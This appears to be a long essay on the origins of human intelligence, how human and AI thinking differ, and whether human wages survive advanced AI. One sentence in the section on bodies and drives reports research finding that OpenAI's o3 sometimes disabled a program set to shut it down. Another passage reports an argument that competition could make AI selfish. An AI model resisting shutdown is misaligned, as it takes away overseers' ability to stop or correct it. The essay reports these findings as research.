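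*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) considers whether evolution and intelligence might be equivalent at some higher level, an idea it calls speculative. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) treats every evolving system as minimising a "loss function", as a neural network does when training reduces its errors. On this account the whole universe is a learning system, though the paper says that "learning" here does not imply a mind or consciousness.

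If evolution counts as an intelligence, the claim that no other intelligence created ours is false, because evolution did. Evolution would then be the uncreated intelligence.

The comparison with machine learning also gives a good reason not to count evolution as an intelligence. People may call a trained network intelligent, but not the learning rule that adjusted its connections. Natural selection corresponds to that rule, and evolution has no counterpart to the developers who chose it. Watson also says that evolution solves new problems without looking ahead.

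Anyone who judges AI purely by results will find it awkward to argue that evolution isn't intelligent because it lacks foresight. Evolution has produced remarkable results, including flight, sonar and the brain, and it would be unfair to demand foresight from evolution but not from machines. A defender of the origin claim can avoid the dispute by saying that no intelligence capable of planning created ours, which is compatible with everything Watson and Szathmáry found.

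### A divine maker or a simulated world

Many religious believers reject this claim. *Antiqua et Nova* calls human intelligence a gift from God and says it reflects the divine intelligence that created all things. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a papal letter on AI, also begins with humanity as God's creation. On this view, human and artificial intelligence were each created by another intelligence, and only God's intelligence was not created.

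The Catholic Church allows that the human body evolved, so a Catholic and an atheist can accept the same fossil evidence and still disagree about whether an intelligence lies behind evolution. They could both accept the weaker claim that no other *creature* made human intelligence.

The simulation argument challenges the claim without relying on religion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilisations like ours survive until they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none that can do so run many, or we almost certainly live in a simulation ourselves. The reasoning rests on a simple fraction:

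$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_P\,\bar N}{f_P\,\bar N + 1}$$

Here $f_P$ is the share of civilisations like ours that reach the stage at which they could run such simulations. $\bar N$ is the average number that each of these runs, and $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the resulting share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated. The formula assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as a real one. If one civilisation in a thousand reaches that stage, and those that do run a million simulations each on average, then $f_P\,\bar N$ is 1,000, and 99.9% of such people are simulated.

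The argument also assumes that simulated people would be conscious, which many philosophers doubt. Bostrom did not conclude that we live in a simulation, only that one of the three possibilities must hold. Even if we do, the simulators may have set up only the laws of physics and let intelligence evolve, and it is unclear whether that would count as creating it. The origin claim still holds because it includes the word "known", and a simulator is only a possible maker. But for anyone who thinks a simulation is likely, the claim would reflect what we don't know about our origin more than how we actually came to exist.

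### Where a chain of makers begins

Whatever the truth about people, some intelligence probably had no intelligent maker. The reasoning takes the form of a regress:

1. An intelligence that makes another exists before the one it makes.
2. The chain of makers behind any intelligence is finite.
3. So every chain begins with an intelligence that no other intelligence made.

If another intelligence made a given intelligence, we can ask what made the maker, and so on back in time. This chain can't loop, because each maker existed before what it made. Since the chain is also finite, it must end at an intelligence that no other intelligence made.

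If every intelligence was made by one that came before it, the chain of makers would have to be infinite. Nothing could think in the first moments after the Big Bang, so any chain within the observable universe must have begun with an intelligence that no other intelligence made. The argument still works for theologians who place God outside time if they replace "came before" with "does not depend on".

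If any intelligences exist, at least one must have had no intelligent maker. This does not establish which one. An atheist can say it was evolved animals, a Catholic can say it was God, and someone who accepts the simulation hypothesis can say it was the outermost simulators. It also does not imply that all chains of creation begin with the same intelligence, so it does not support the claim that human intelligence is the only one without an intelligent maker.

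Boudry and Friederich argue that if alien intelligences had been designed by other aliens, tracing the designers back would almost certainly lead to natural selection, the only known natural mechanism that produces functional complexity. So if astronomers ever detected a machine intelligence from elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against the claim that human intelligence is the only one not created by another intelligence. This would hold even if the machine's makers had died out, because an evolved intelligence had probably started that chain too.

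#### Human text and AI that builds AI

Scaruffi wrote in 2018 that no machine had created a superior machine. AI systems now do part of the research behind their successors, and they may one day do all of it. Suppose an AI designs a better one without human help, and this happens ten times in a row. An AI would have directly created the tenth successor, but its origin would still trace back to the people who built the first AI.

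Today's language models also depend on people for what they know, because they learned from human writing. People depend on other people's words as well, so this is not the deeper difference between them. Almost everything a mathematician knows, for example, came from teachers and books.

AI may also come to depend much less on human text. Sutton gives AlphaZero as an early example. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) presents his case for a general move from human data to learning through interaction. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously in this way. In a talk covered by MIT Sloan, Hinton said he expects digital intelligence to absorb everything people have created and then start to experience the world directly. Such AI would still have been created by another intelligence.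 People devised AlphaZero's learning method, for example, even though they supplied no games for it to study.

Agüera y Arcas has explored on a computer how self-reproducing entities can arise from random beginnings. Nothing intelligent has come out of such work, but if a mind did, people would have had very little part in creating it.

| Mind | Did an intelligence devise the process that made it able to think? | Main source of its knowledge |
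|---|---|---|
| A person | No, unless a god or simulator did | Experience and other people |
| A sheepdog | Partly, through breeding | Experience and training by people |
| A language model | Yes | Text by people |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Games against itself |
| An AI that another AI designed | Yes | People, other AIs or its own experience |
| A mind that evolved from random code | Only the computer and its basic rules | Its own experience |

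Only the middle column matters for the origin claim. The person and the language model differ there, although both learn mainly from people. In the last row, the programmers' relation to the mind is roughly the one simulators would have to us if they had set up only our physics. Someone who says the programmers created that mind should also say that such simulators would have created us.

### What an uncreated origin would mean

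Even if human intelligence is the only one not created by another intelligence, that is no reason to doubt that AI could reach superintelligence. A product can exceed its maker, as chess programs exceed their programmers at chess, and evolution produced minds without having one. Boudry and Friederich, who stress that the brain evolved, call it foolish to suppose that nothing could surpass human intelligence.

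Scaruffi concludes instead that the engineer is intelligent and the machine is not. But if a machine's intelligence is credited to its maker, the engineer's must be credited to evolution, and then the engineer is not intelligent either. The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee has a better objection, reported in The Next Web (2021). He says present AI is not truly intelligent because it solves problems that people chose, whereas a truly intelligent system would have its own goals. He sees AI as an extension of human intelligence, much as brains are an extension of "genetic intelligence". His comparison suggests that AI could come to have its own goals, because brains evolved by helping to spread genes, yet people have goals that conflict with this, as their use of contraception shows.

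Origin may affect what a mind wants more than what it can do. Natural selection often favours selfishness, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will make advanced AI selfish too. AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones, which is all that natural selection requires. Boudry and Friederich answer that developers select with foresight, as breeders do, and can favour obedience. But they agree that if AI systems "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, selection could make them dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears.

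Human intelligence evolved without being created by another intelligence, and no advance in AI can change that. Its status as the only such intelligence is less secure. That would end if another evolved civilisation were discovered, and could end if another species on Earth slowly evolved similar intelligence.

Whether this history gives human intelligence any value is a separate dispute. One argument that it does compares human intelligence to an original painting, which people value more than a perfect copy. In experiments published in 2012, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom traced this preference partly to seeing the original as a unique creative performance and partly to the artist's physical contact with it. Both reasons require an artist, and human intelligence had none if the origin claim is true. The comparison therefore works better for a believer in God than for someone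 who thinks our intelligence has no maker. It also treats AI as a copy of a human mind, which is true only if the AI is an emulation.

One objection is that valuing a mind for its origin commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging something by where it came from instead of by what it is. A proof is just as valid if it came to someone in a dream. But origin sometimes matters. A perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless, and a widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for an identical one. A mind's origin is irrelevant to judging its ability, though it may matter to how much people cherish it. The widow values her ring because of her marriage, however, and having no maker does not by itself give a mind a relationship with anyone.

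People have also drawn on opposite accounts of human origins to conclude that humans are special. *Antiqua et Nova* bases human dignity on creation in the image of God. It warns against giving AI undue worth because AI "remains a creation of human hands" (reproduced in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3*, 2025). The physicist Gleiser (2014) holds that being the result of chance makes people *more* special. If either origin can make people special, writers on each side probably already valued people and then found a reason in the origin they accepted.

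Schneider, in *A blooming tree*, prefers not to base human value on any difference from computers, since machines may acquire whatever trait we pick. Not having been created by another intelligence avoids that risk, because no machine that people build could acquire this trait. But it is an odd reason for pride, and coming first is not always flattering. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* discusses Musk's 2014 remark that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

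## How human thinking differs from that of AI systems

Human minds and AI systems differ in how they learn, solve problems and share what they know. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Griffiths traces many of these differences to three human limits: a short life, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. He expects some "flavor" of intelligence to remain uniquely human even if machines outperform people, because machines need not work within these limits.

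### Three limits and the abilities they produce

Short lives force people to learn from little data. An 80-year life lasts about 700,000 hours, and people have to learn some things much faster than that. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would probably be killed before seeing that many. People can learn from so little because they have good inductive biases, which are the factors other than data that lead a learner to favour some conclusions over others. AI developers can often collect more data instead, and this has tended to work better than designing good biases.

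The length of a life also affects how long exploring is worthwhile. Suppose a familiar restaurant gives a diner 6 points of enjoyment and a new one is equally likely to give 3 or 8. On the diner's last night in town, the familiar restaurant is better, because the new one averages only 5.5. With ten nights left, the diner should try the new one and then stay with whichever is better. That plan averages 68.5 points in total, compared with 60 for never trying the new one. A system with no fixed lifespan could benefit from exploring for longer, and one copy of it could try the restaurant on behalf of all the others.

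People have small brains, so they have to divide problems into parts and reuse old solutions. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, and a computer can find the shortest solution using a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a booklet and have subgoals such as completing one side first. With enough computing power, a system can plan to the end without subgoals, which is why Go experts have found some AI moves alien.

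Griffiths describes the human problem as choosing which computation $c$ to carry out, so as to maximise

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x \mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

- $a$ is an action, $x$ is a possible outcome, and $u(x)$ is how good that outcome would be.
- $p_c(x \mid a)$ is the thinker's estimate, after carrying out $c$, of how likely the outcome is if they take the action.
- $\text{cost}(c)$ is the cost of the thinking itself.

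If another hour of thought would improve a decision by $10 on average, it is worth paying for from a computer that costs $1 an hour but not from a consultant who charges $100. Rules of thumb that look irrational to a psychologist can therefore be a sensible way for people to use their limited brainpower.

The last limit is slow communication, which makes language and teaching necessary. It also explains why people have institutions such as scientific journals, which collect more knowledge than one person could acquire in a lifetime. A system that can copy what it has learned directly into another system needs none of these.

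Today's AI is more like people in these respects than Griffiths's account might suggest. Language models write out intermediate steps, and AI agents divide up projects and message one another in English. They probably picked up some of these habits from human text, but their computing power is limited too. Griffiths also acknowledges that all vertebrates share the three limits. The limits may therefore help explain how people differ from machines, but they can't explain why people write books and other vertebrates don't.

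### How large the differences are

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimate that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total by college age at about 350 million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 70,000 times as many words as a person has encountered by college age.

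Published summaries of this gap vary. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts it at three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures, 100 million words for a 13-year-old and 15 trillion tokens for the model Llama 3, differ by a factor of 150,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

Counting only words exaggerates how much less data children learn from than language models do, because children hear words while looking at and handling things. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text. However, much of this visual data is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk and reason without it.

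Feng and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of conversations in 20 children's homes. When trained on all 2.8 million tokens, the best models picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better than guessing on basic knowledge of the world. These results can't be fairly compared with a child's, because 2.8 million tokens is less than a third of the lowest estimate of what one child hears.

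Evolution may account for some of the gap. Griffiths suggests that it gave people the equivalent of a model's initial training, so that machine learning combines in one step what people get first from evolution and then from childhood. On that view, one should compare the speed of human learning with how quickly an already trained model picks up something new.

A human brain uses far less power than a large AI data centre. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's consumption at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 15 watts. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, enough for about 52 million brains at 20 watts each. At full power, it would use as much energy in 12 seconds as a brain would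 use in its first 20 years at a constant 20 watts.

But a data centre can serve millions of users at once, and a brain needs a body, which uses four or five times as much energy as the brain alone. Counting whole bodies, the data centre uses as much energy as 10 to 13 million people. If it did more intellectual work than that many people could, it would be more efficient than they are.

#### The embodiment factor

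The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence combines computing and communication in a single measure. In *Living Together* (2017), Lawrence defines the "embodiment factor" as

$$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{computing power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$$

His rough figures are:

| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (operations per second) | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
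| Communication (bits per second) | 10<sup>9</sup> | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10<sup>16</sup> |

The figure of 100 is rounded up from an estimate of 60 bits a second for talking or reading. The brain's computing power is much less certain, because 10<sup>18</sup> is an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain. With the lower estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>, the human factor falls to 10<sup>13</sup>, which is still a trillion times the computer's. The computer's low factor applies only when it communicates with other machines, because a person can take in a chatbot's output only as fast as they can read.

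Lawrence argues that because people can share so little of what they think, they have to build detailed models of one another. He illustrates this with a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him, in which two people understand a great deal while exchanging almost no information. A man knows that his partner's mother has been seriously ill. He comes home, finds his partner sitting in silence, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows her mother has died.

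### How people and models learn something new

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. A right answer from an AI system, a baby or an animal can have an unexpected cause. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was reading his questioners' body language.

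Mitchell's group looked for unexpected causes behind AI models' answers to visual puzzles (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). The study used 480 puzzles in which a solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing and must apply the same change to a new grid. People and models also had to state the rule in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that encoded their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

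OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles and people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's right answers. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models got grids of numbers, which make numerical rules more likely. When o3 got pictures, it solved only 29% of the puzzles, though it stated the intended rule for 40%. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that people and AI models can get similar scores using different methods.

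Testing a solver on more grids can show whether it has the right rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 similar puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to models whose weights are public. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If errors were spread at random, a model with a 63% success rate would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the models seem to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. The models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by broader concepts such as "inside and outside". The paper does not report how people do on the new puzzles.

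Games with hidden rules test learning more directly. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models with 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, whereas older game-playing programs needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of the levels and the best model solved 65%, but under different conditions. People had a minute per level, while the models had a step limit and some general hints. After a first win, people typically won again in 32 steps and the models in 45 to 88. Some smaller models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had described a shorter one in their written reasoning. The larger models rarely did this.

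*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games, while each of the 70 was won by at least one person on a first attempt. That is a much higher standard than an average person would set, because it combines the successes of all the human players, who were mostly keen puzzle-solvers. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without knowing the rules and 69 when it had them, so discovering the rules was the hard part. On levels that both Gemini and people beat, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49.

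Models can take much longer than people to do the same task. In *AI GameStore* (2026), they took 12 to 18 times as long to play 100 games, because they often paused for minutes to reason.

These results make it hard to argue that only people can learn quickly. Trained models can learn some new games in about as few steps as people do, though they fail at more games than people do. Their weights stay fixed, so they also normally lose what they have learned when the session ends, unless they can store notes.

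*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer as people do. Wu and colleagues gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments about everyday reasoning, such as how much blame someone deserves for a bad outcome. The measure, $R^2$, is 1 when a model's average answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 when the two are unrelated. The best models scored 0.59 on text and 0.43 on video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.93 on text and 0.92 on video.

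Many of these questions have no correct answer, so a low $R^2$ means a model is different but not necessarily worse, and it doesn't seem to mean the model is better either. On the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Bodies, death and drives

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute chatbots' present limits to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. They argue that both contribute to humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis suggests that a system can do important intellectual work without a body, at least in mathematics and with a mathematician's help. A body may matter more for learning how objects behave. In Wu and colleagues' image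 and video experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers resembled people's least on physical reasoning.

Having a body also gives people needs. Hunger, pain, fear and affection make some things matter to a child long before the child can reason about them. Engineers could program a robot to recharge its battery and avoid damage, which would reproduce what hunger and pain do but not necessarily how they feel. A system can act as if it had a survival instinct without having one. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a program that was going to shut it down, possibly only because a shutdown would have kept it from finishing its task.

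Because humans die, some of their choices involve sacrifices that an AI system's choices do not. A woman who spends ten years caring for her father gives up ten of her limited years, whereas a company can run another copy of a model for as long as it pays for the computers. A firefighter who enters a burning building may die, while a robot with a backup would lose only its hardware. Mortality does not make the firefighter better at the job, and the robot's owners could send it into more dangerous fires, but mortality is a large part of why people admire the firefighter.

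### Whether consciousness depends on life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including signals from inside the body, such as the heartbeat.
2. It makes these internal predictions in order to regulate the body and keep it alive.
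3. Emotions, and the basic feeling of being a living body, are what this regulation is like from the inside.
4. The work of staying alive continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, so the brain has no clean division between software and hardware.

If this is right, running the right program may not be enough for consciousness. Seth compares simulating a brain on a computer to simulating a storm, which does not make anything wet.

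The first two steps have considerable support, but the third is a hypothesis about what feelings are. Even if all four are true, they may describe only how consciousness arose in animals. Machines might reach it by another route, as they did with flight.

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what its parts do and how they interact, whatever they are made of. They can reply that some simulations do what they simulate, since a simulated calculator really does add. Chalmers supports their view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps saying she sees bright red. If her experience gradually faded, she would be badly wrong about it while otherwise thinking normally. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers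 finds both implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same.

A defender of Seth can reply that no chip could do everything a neuron does unless it was also alive. That may be true, but it supports Seth's view only if the functions the chip lacks are the ones that matter for experience. The two sides disagree about that, and nobody has a test that both would accept. Functionalism doesn't imply that today's language models are conscious, because their organisation is very different from a brain's.

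### Shared attention and culture

The way people learn from one another sets them apart from other animals, whereas Griffiths's three limits do not. The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces this difference to shared attention. Around their first birthday, babies start pointing at things just so that someone else will look too. Apes in captivity point to get food, but rarely to share an interest. In a 2007 study that Tomasello co-wrote, two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on problems that involved learning from others or communicating. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* cites Tomasello when it contrasts children, who learn language through such interactions, with models that learn from fixed collections of text.

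The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people owe their achievements less to individual cleverness than to knowledge that builds up over generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare a fern called nardoo safely, but the explorers ate it after leaving out important steps. They grew steadily weaker, and all but one of them died.

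A group can build up such knowledge even if no member works out why it is right. Griffiths compares the process to an algorithm called a particle filter. Suppose 20 of 100 villagers believe that a plant is safe only after washing, and this belief is four times as good at predicting who falls ill as the belief the other 80 hold. If young people choose whom to learn from in proportion to past success, half of the next generation will believe that the plant needs washing, and 80% of the generation after that.

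Language models get much of this accumulated knowledge from their training text, and they have begun to add to it with results such as the Riemann proof. People are therefore no longer the only participants in cumulative culture. Shared attention is harder to judge. A chatbot can discuss a photograph with the person who took it, but a baby who points at an aeroplane wants someone else to see it too. If a chatbot experiences nothing, it cannot share an experience in that sense, however good its replies are.

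### Which differences better AI could remove

| Difference | Group | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| People keep learning from their work | Gap that better AI could close | A barrier that no design or training method overcomes |
| People need far less data | Gap that better AI could close | If data stays plentiful, it may not affect results |
| People are better at some visual and physical reasoning | Gap that better AI could close | Robots or video training may not be enough |
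| Brains run on about 20 watts | Gap that better AI could close | Energy per task may already favour AI on some work |
| People rely on subgoals and rules of thumb | Difference in method | AI may keep using them too |
| Models solve some puzzles by unintended rules | Difference in method | It becomes a gap if the rules fail on new cases |
| People teach and talk instead of copying knowledge | Difference in method | It becomes a gap if AI teaches people badly |
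| Evolved drives shape what people care about | Difference in method, and may matter in itself | Engineers could imitate what the drives do |
| People have one life to spend | Matters without bringing an advantage | Operators could make an AI system impossible to copy |
| People are conscious | Matters without bringing an advantage | It becomes a gap if thinking up new concepts requires experience, as Lerchner argues |
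| People share attention and experience | Matters without bringing an advantage | AI could share in it if it became conscious |

The differences that better AI could close are the least likely to last, since developers are working on all of them. Those that matter but bring no advantage would remain however much AI's performance improved, though it is an open question whether AI will always lack consciousness.

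### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks talk of "superhuman" AI leaves out what matters most about people. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. She argues that the word "superhuman" encourages people to devalue human agency and to confuse minds with tools that mirror them.

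One reply is that "superhuman" normally refers to a particular ability. A crane has superhuman strength, and nobody concludes that it is more than human. But this mistake is easier to make with intelligence, because people have long treated reason as the essence of being human. Definitions of superintelligence concern only performance, but someone who reads that a machine is "better than humans" may well conclude that it is more than human.

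Vallor is too confident in saying that an AI tool is "dark inside", since the question of consciousness is unsettled. Some parts of moral intelligence are tasks, such as noticing whom a plan would hurt, and AI may become better at them than most people. But her objection does not depend on AI failing at those tasks. A chatbot may give a hospital patient better medical advice than any visitor, but the patient may still want a friend to come.

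## Whether human work would keep its value

A hospital patient may want a friend to visit, but the friend doesn't earn an income from visiting. Most people live on what others pay for their work. They might still be paid even if AI did everything better and more cheaply, because the economic principle of comparative advantage implies that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at everything.

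### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other output by doing it than anyone else would. The economics writer Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues on this basis that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI beat them at every task. In a version of his example, one AI system and one person can each spend an hour seeing patients or designing circuits:

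| | Patients per hour | Designs per hour | Designs given up per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The AI system is five times as fast as the person at seeing patients and forty times as fast at design. It takes 12 minutes to see two patients, and could have made four designs in that time. The person takes an hour to see them, and could have made only half a design. Suppose the system's owner pays the person two designs to see the patients. The owner then has two more designs than if the system had seen them, and the person has four times as many as they could have made in that hour. Both gain, even though the AI system is better at both tasks.

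This works only because the AI system's time is scarce. Smith compares the system to a venture capitalist who employs a secretary even though he types faster, because there is only one of him and his time is worth more in meetings. For AI, the equivalent limit is computing power. A person can see patients without using any, which leaves more for design.

### The cost of replacing a person

Now suppose the owner can rent a second AI system for 50 cents an hour. It would see the two patients in 12 minutes, at a cost of 10 cents, so a buyer who does not care who does the work will pay a person no more than 10 cents for that hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in seeing patients, but it no longer brings a living wage. In general,

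$$w \le p \times c$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $p$ is the price of an hour of computing, and $c$ is the number of computing hours needed to do what the person does in one hour. Here $p$ is $0.50 and $c$ is 0.2.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) makes the same objection to relying on comparative advantage. The principle shows that both sides gain from trade, but people could still earn too little to buy food. How low $p$ could go is an empirical question. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of an additional unit of any measurable work to fall to zero.

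Smith replies that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so there is always a more valuable use for each computer than replacing a doctor. He concludes that no amount of computing could make comparative advantage irrelevant. But when computing earns more than it costs to produce, companies have a reason to produce more of it. They put it to its most valuable uses first, then to less valuable ones, and stop only when the next use is worth about as much as the computing costs. If computing is cheap enough to produce, they will eventually use it to replace the doctor.

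So Smith's case depends on something stopping companies from producing more computing power. He points out that the cost of a chip factory has been doubling every four years, and that such bottlenecks do not affect what people need to live. In a preface to a 2026 repost, he adds that the article can be read as a case for limiting data centres. A limit strict enough to raise the price of computing to $100 an hour would raise the wage ceiling in the example to $20. It would also leave fewer AI doctors and engineers, so everyone would go without some of what AI could have produced.

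### Wages before and after the last task

The ceiling applies only to work that AI can do. Until AI can do everything, automation may raise wages. Smith summarises a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which human work complements machine work until machines take over the last task.

Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and each of 100 workers can do one task a day. Together they make ten products a day, or 0.1 per worker. If cheap machines take over nine of the tasks, all 100 people can work on the tenth. They then make 100 products a day, and apart from the small cost of the machines, each worker earns ten times as much as before. If a machine can later do the tenth task for the price of a hundredth of a product, wages fall by 99%, to a tenth of what they were at the start.

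In Korinek and Suh's model the final fall is also sudden, though wages don't reach zero. Wages can keep rising indefinitely only if some tasks remain that people alone can do, so it matters greatly for wages whether AI would outperform people at *every* task or only at nearly every task. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people's work is safe.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the economy in the long run. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which need not.

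In this model, AI ends up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, even those in which people have a comparative advantage. If AI did only engineering and people did all the medicine, engineering would grow with the supply of computing while medicine stayed the same size. Beyond some point, it would be better to move some of the computing to medicine. If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes

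$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

- $Y$ is output, and $Q$ is the total amount of computing.
- $A$ is the output that one unit of computing produces.
- $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$.
- $c_s$ is the computing needed to replace one of them at whichever of their tasks needs the most.

Each person's wage is $A c_s$, the amount they add to output. This stays constant as $Q$ grows, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that replacing a brain takes at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second. If computers could do a hundred times as much, workers would get about 1% of all income.

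Some supplementary work might still be done entirely by people, but this isn't very encouraging. In the model, so many people are available for such work that their wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

### What a low wage would buy

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If their share fell from 60% to 50% while output per worker doubled, wages would rise by two-thirds. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. But in their model, more automation reduces wages once the share drops below a certain level, so their estimates are no reason to expect wages to hold up if the share fell close to zero.

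Restrepo goes further and proves that, under his assumptions, average wages after AGI are at least as high as before. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If markets are efficient, they must already be producing at least that much outside the zone. Wages could still fall to 10 cents an hour, because prices would fall too. Someone who earns $30 an hour works two hours to buy $60 of groceries. At 10 cents an hour, they would still work two hours if the groceries cost 20 cents.

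The proof fails if something else is scarce. The zone without AI would need land, for example, and AI companies might outbid its residents for it. If expensive farmland kept the price of the groceries at $6, someone earning 10 cents an hour would have to work 60 hours to buy them. Restrepo accepts this limitation but thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Barnett's pessimism comes from the same scarcity. He assumes that AGI can replace people in all work, and models output as

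$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $W$ is land, which nobody can produce. A worker's wage is the output that one more worker adds, and every AI worker counts as additional labour. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, wages change as follows:

| What happens | Wage compared with before |
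|---|---|
| AI makes labour 100 times as plentiful | 16% |
| Capital grows 100-fold too | 63% |
| Technology also becomes twice as productive | 126% |

In this model, better technology can outweigh the scarcity of land, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives. But he argues that technology can't improve forever, since even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>. Once progress slowed, each additional AI worker would push wages down, and since AI workers may need less energy than people, wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. He puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These dates are guesses, and the model supports them much less well than it supports the direction of change.

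Barnett and Restrepo both assume that machines can do physical work, but AI could be superintelligent without being able to do it. If robots lagged behind, cheap engineering and planning could make builders and electricians more valuable, much as automating nine tasks raised the value of the tenth. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the American economy is 32% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Compared with the same world without AI, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower, while wages in other occupations grow faster.

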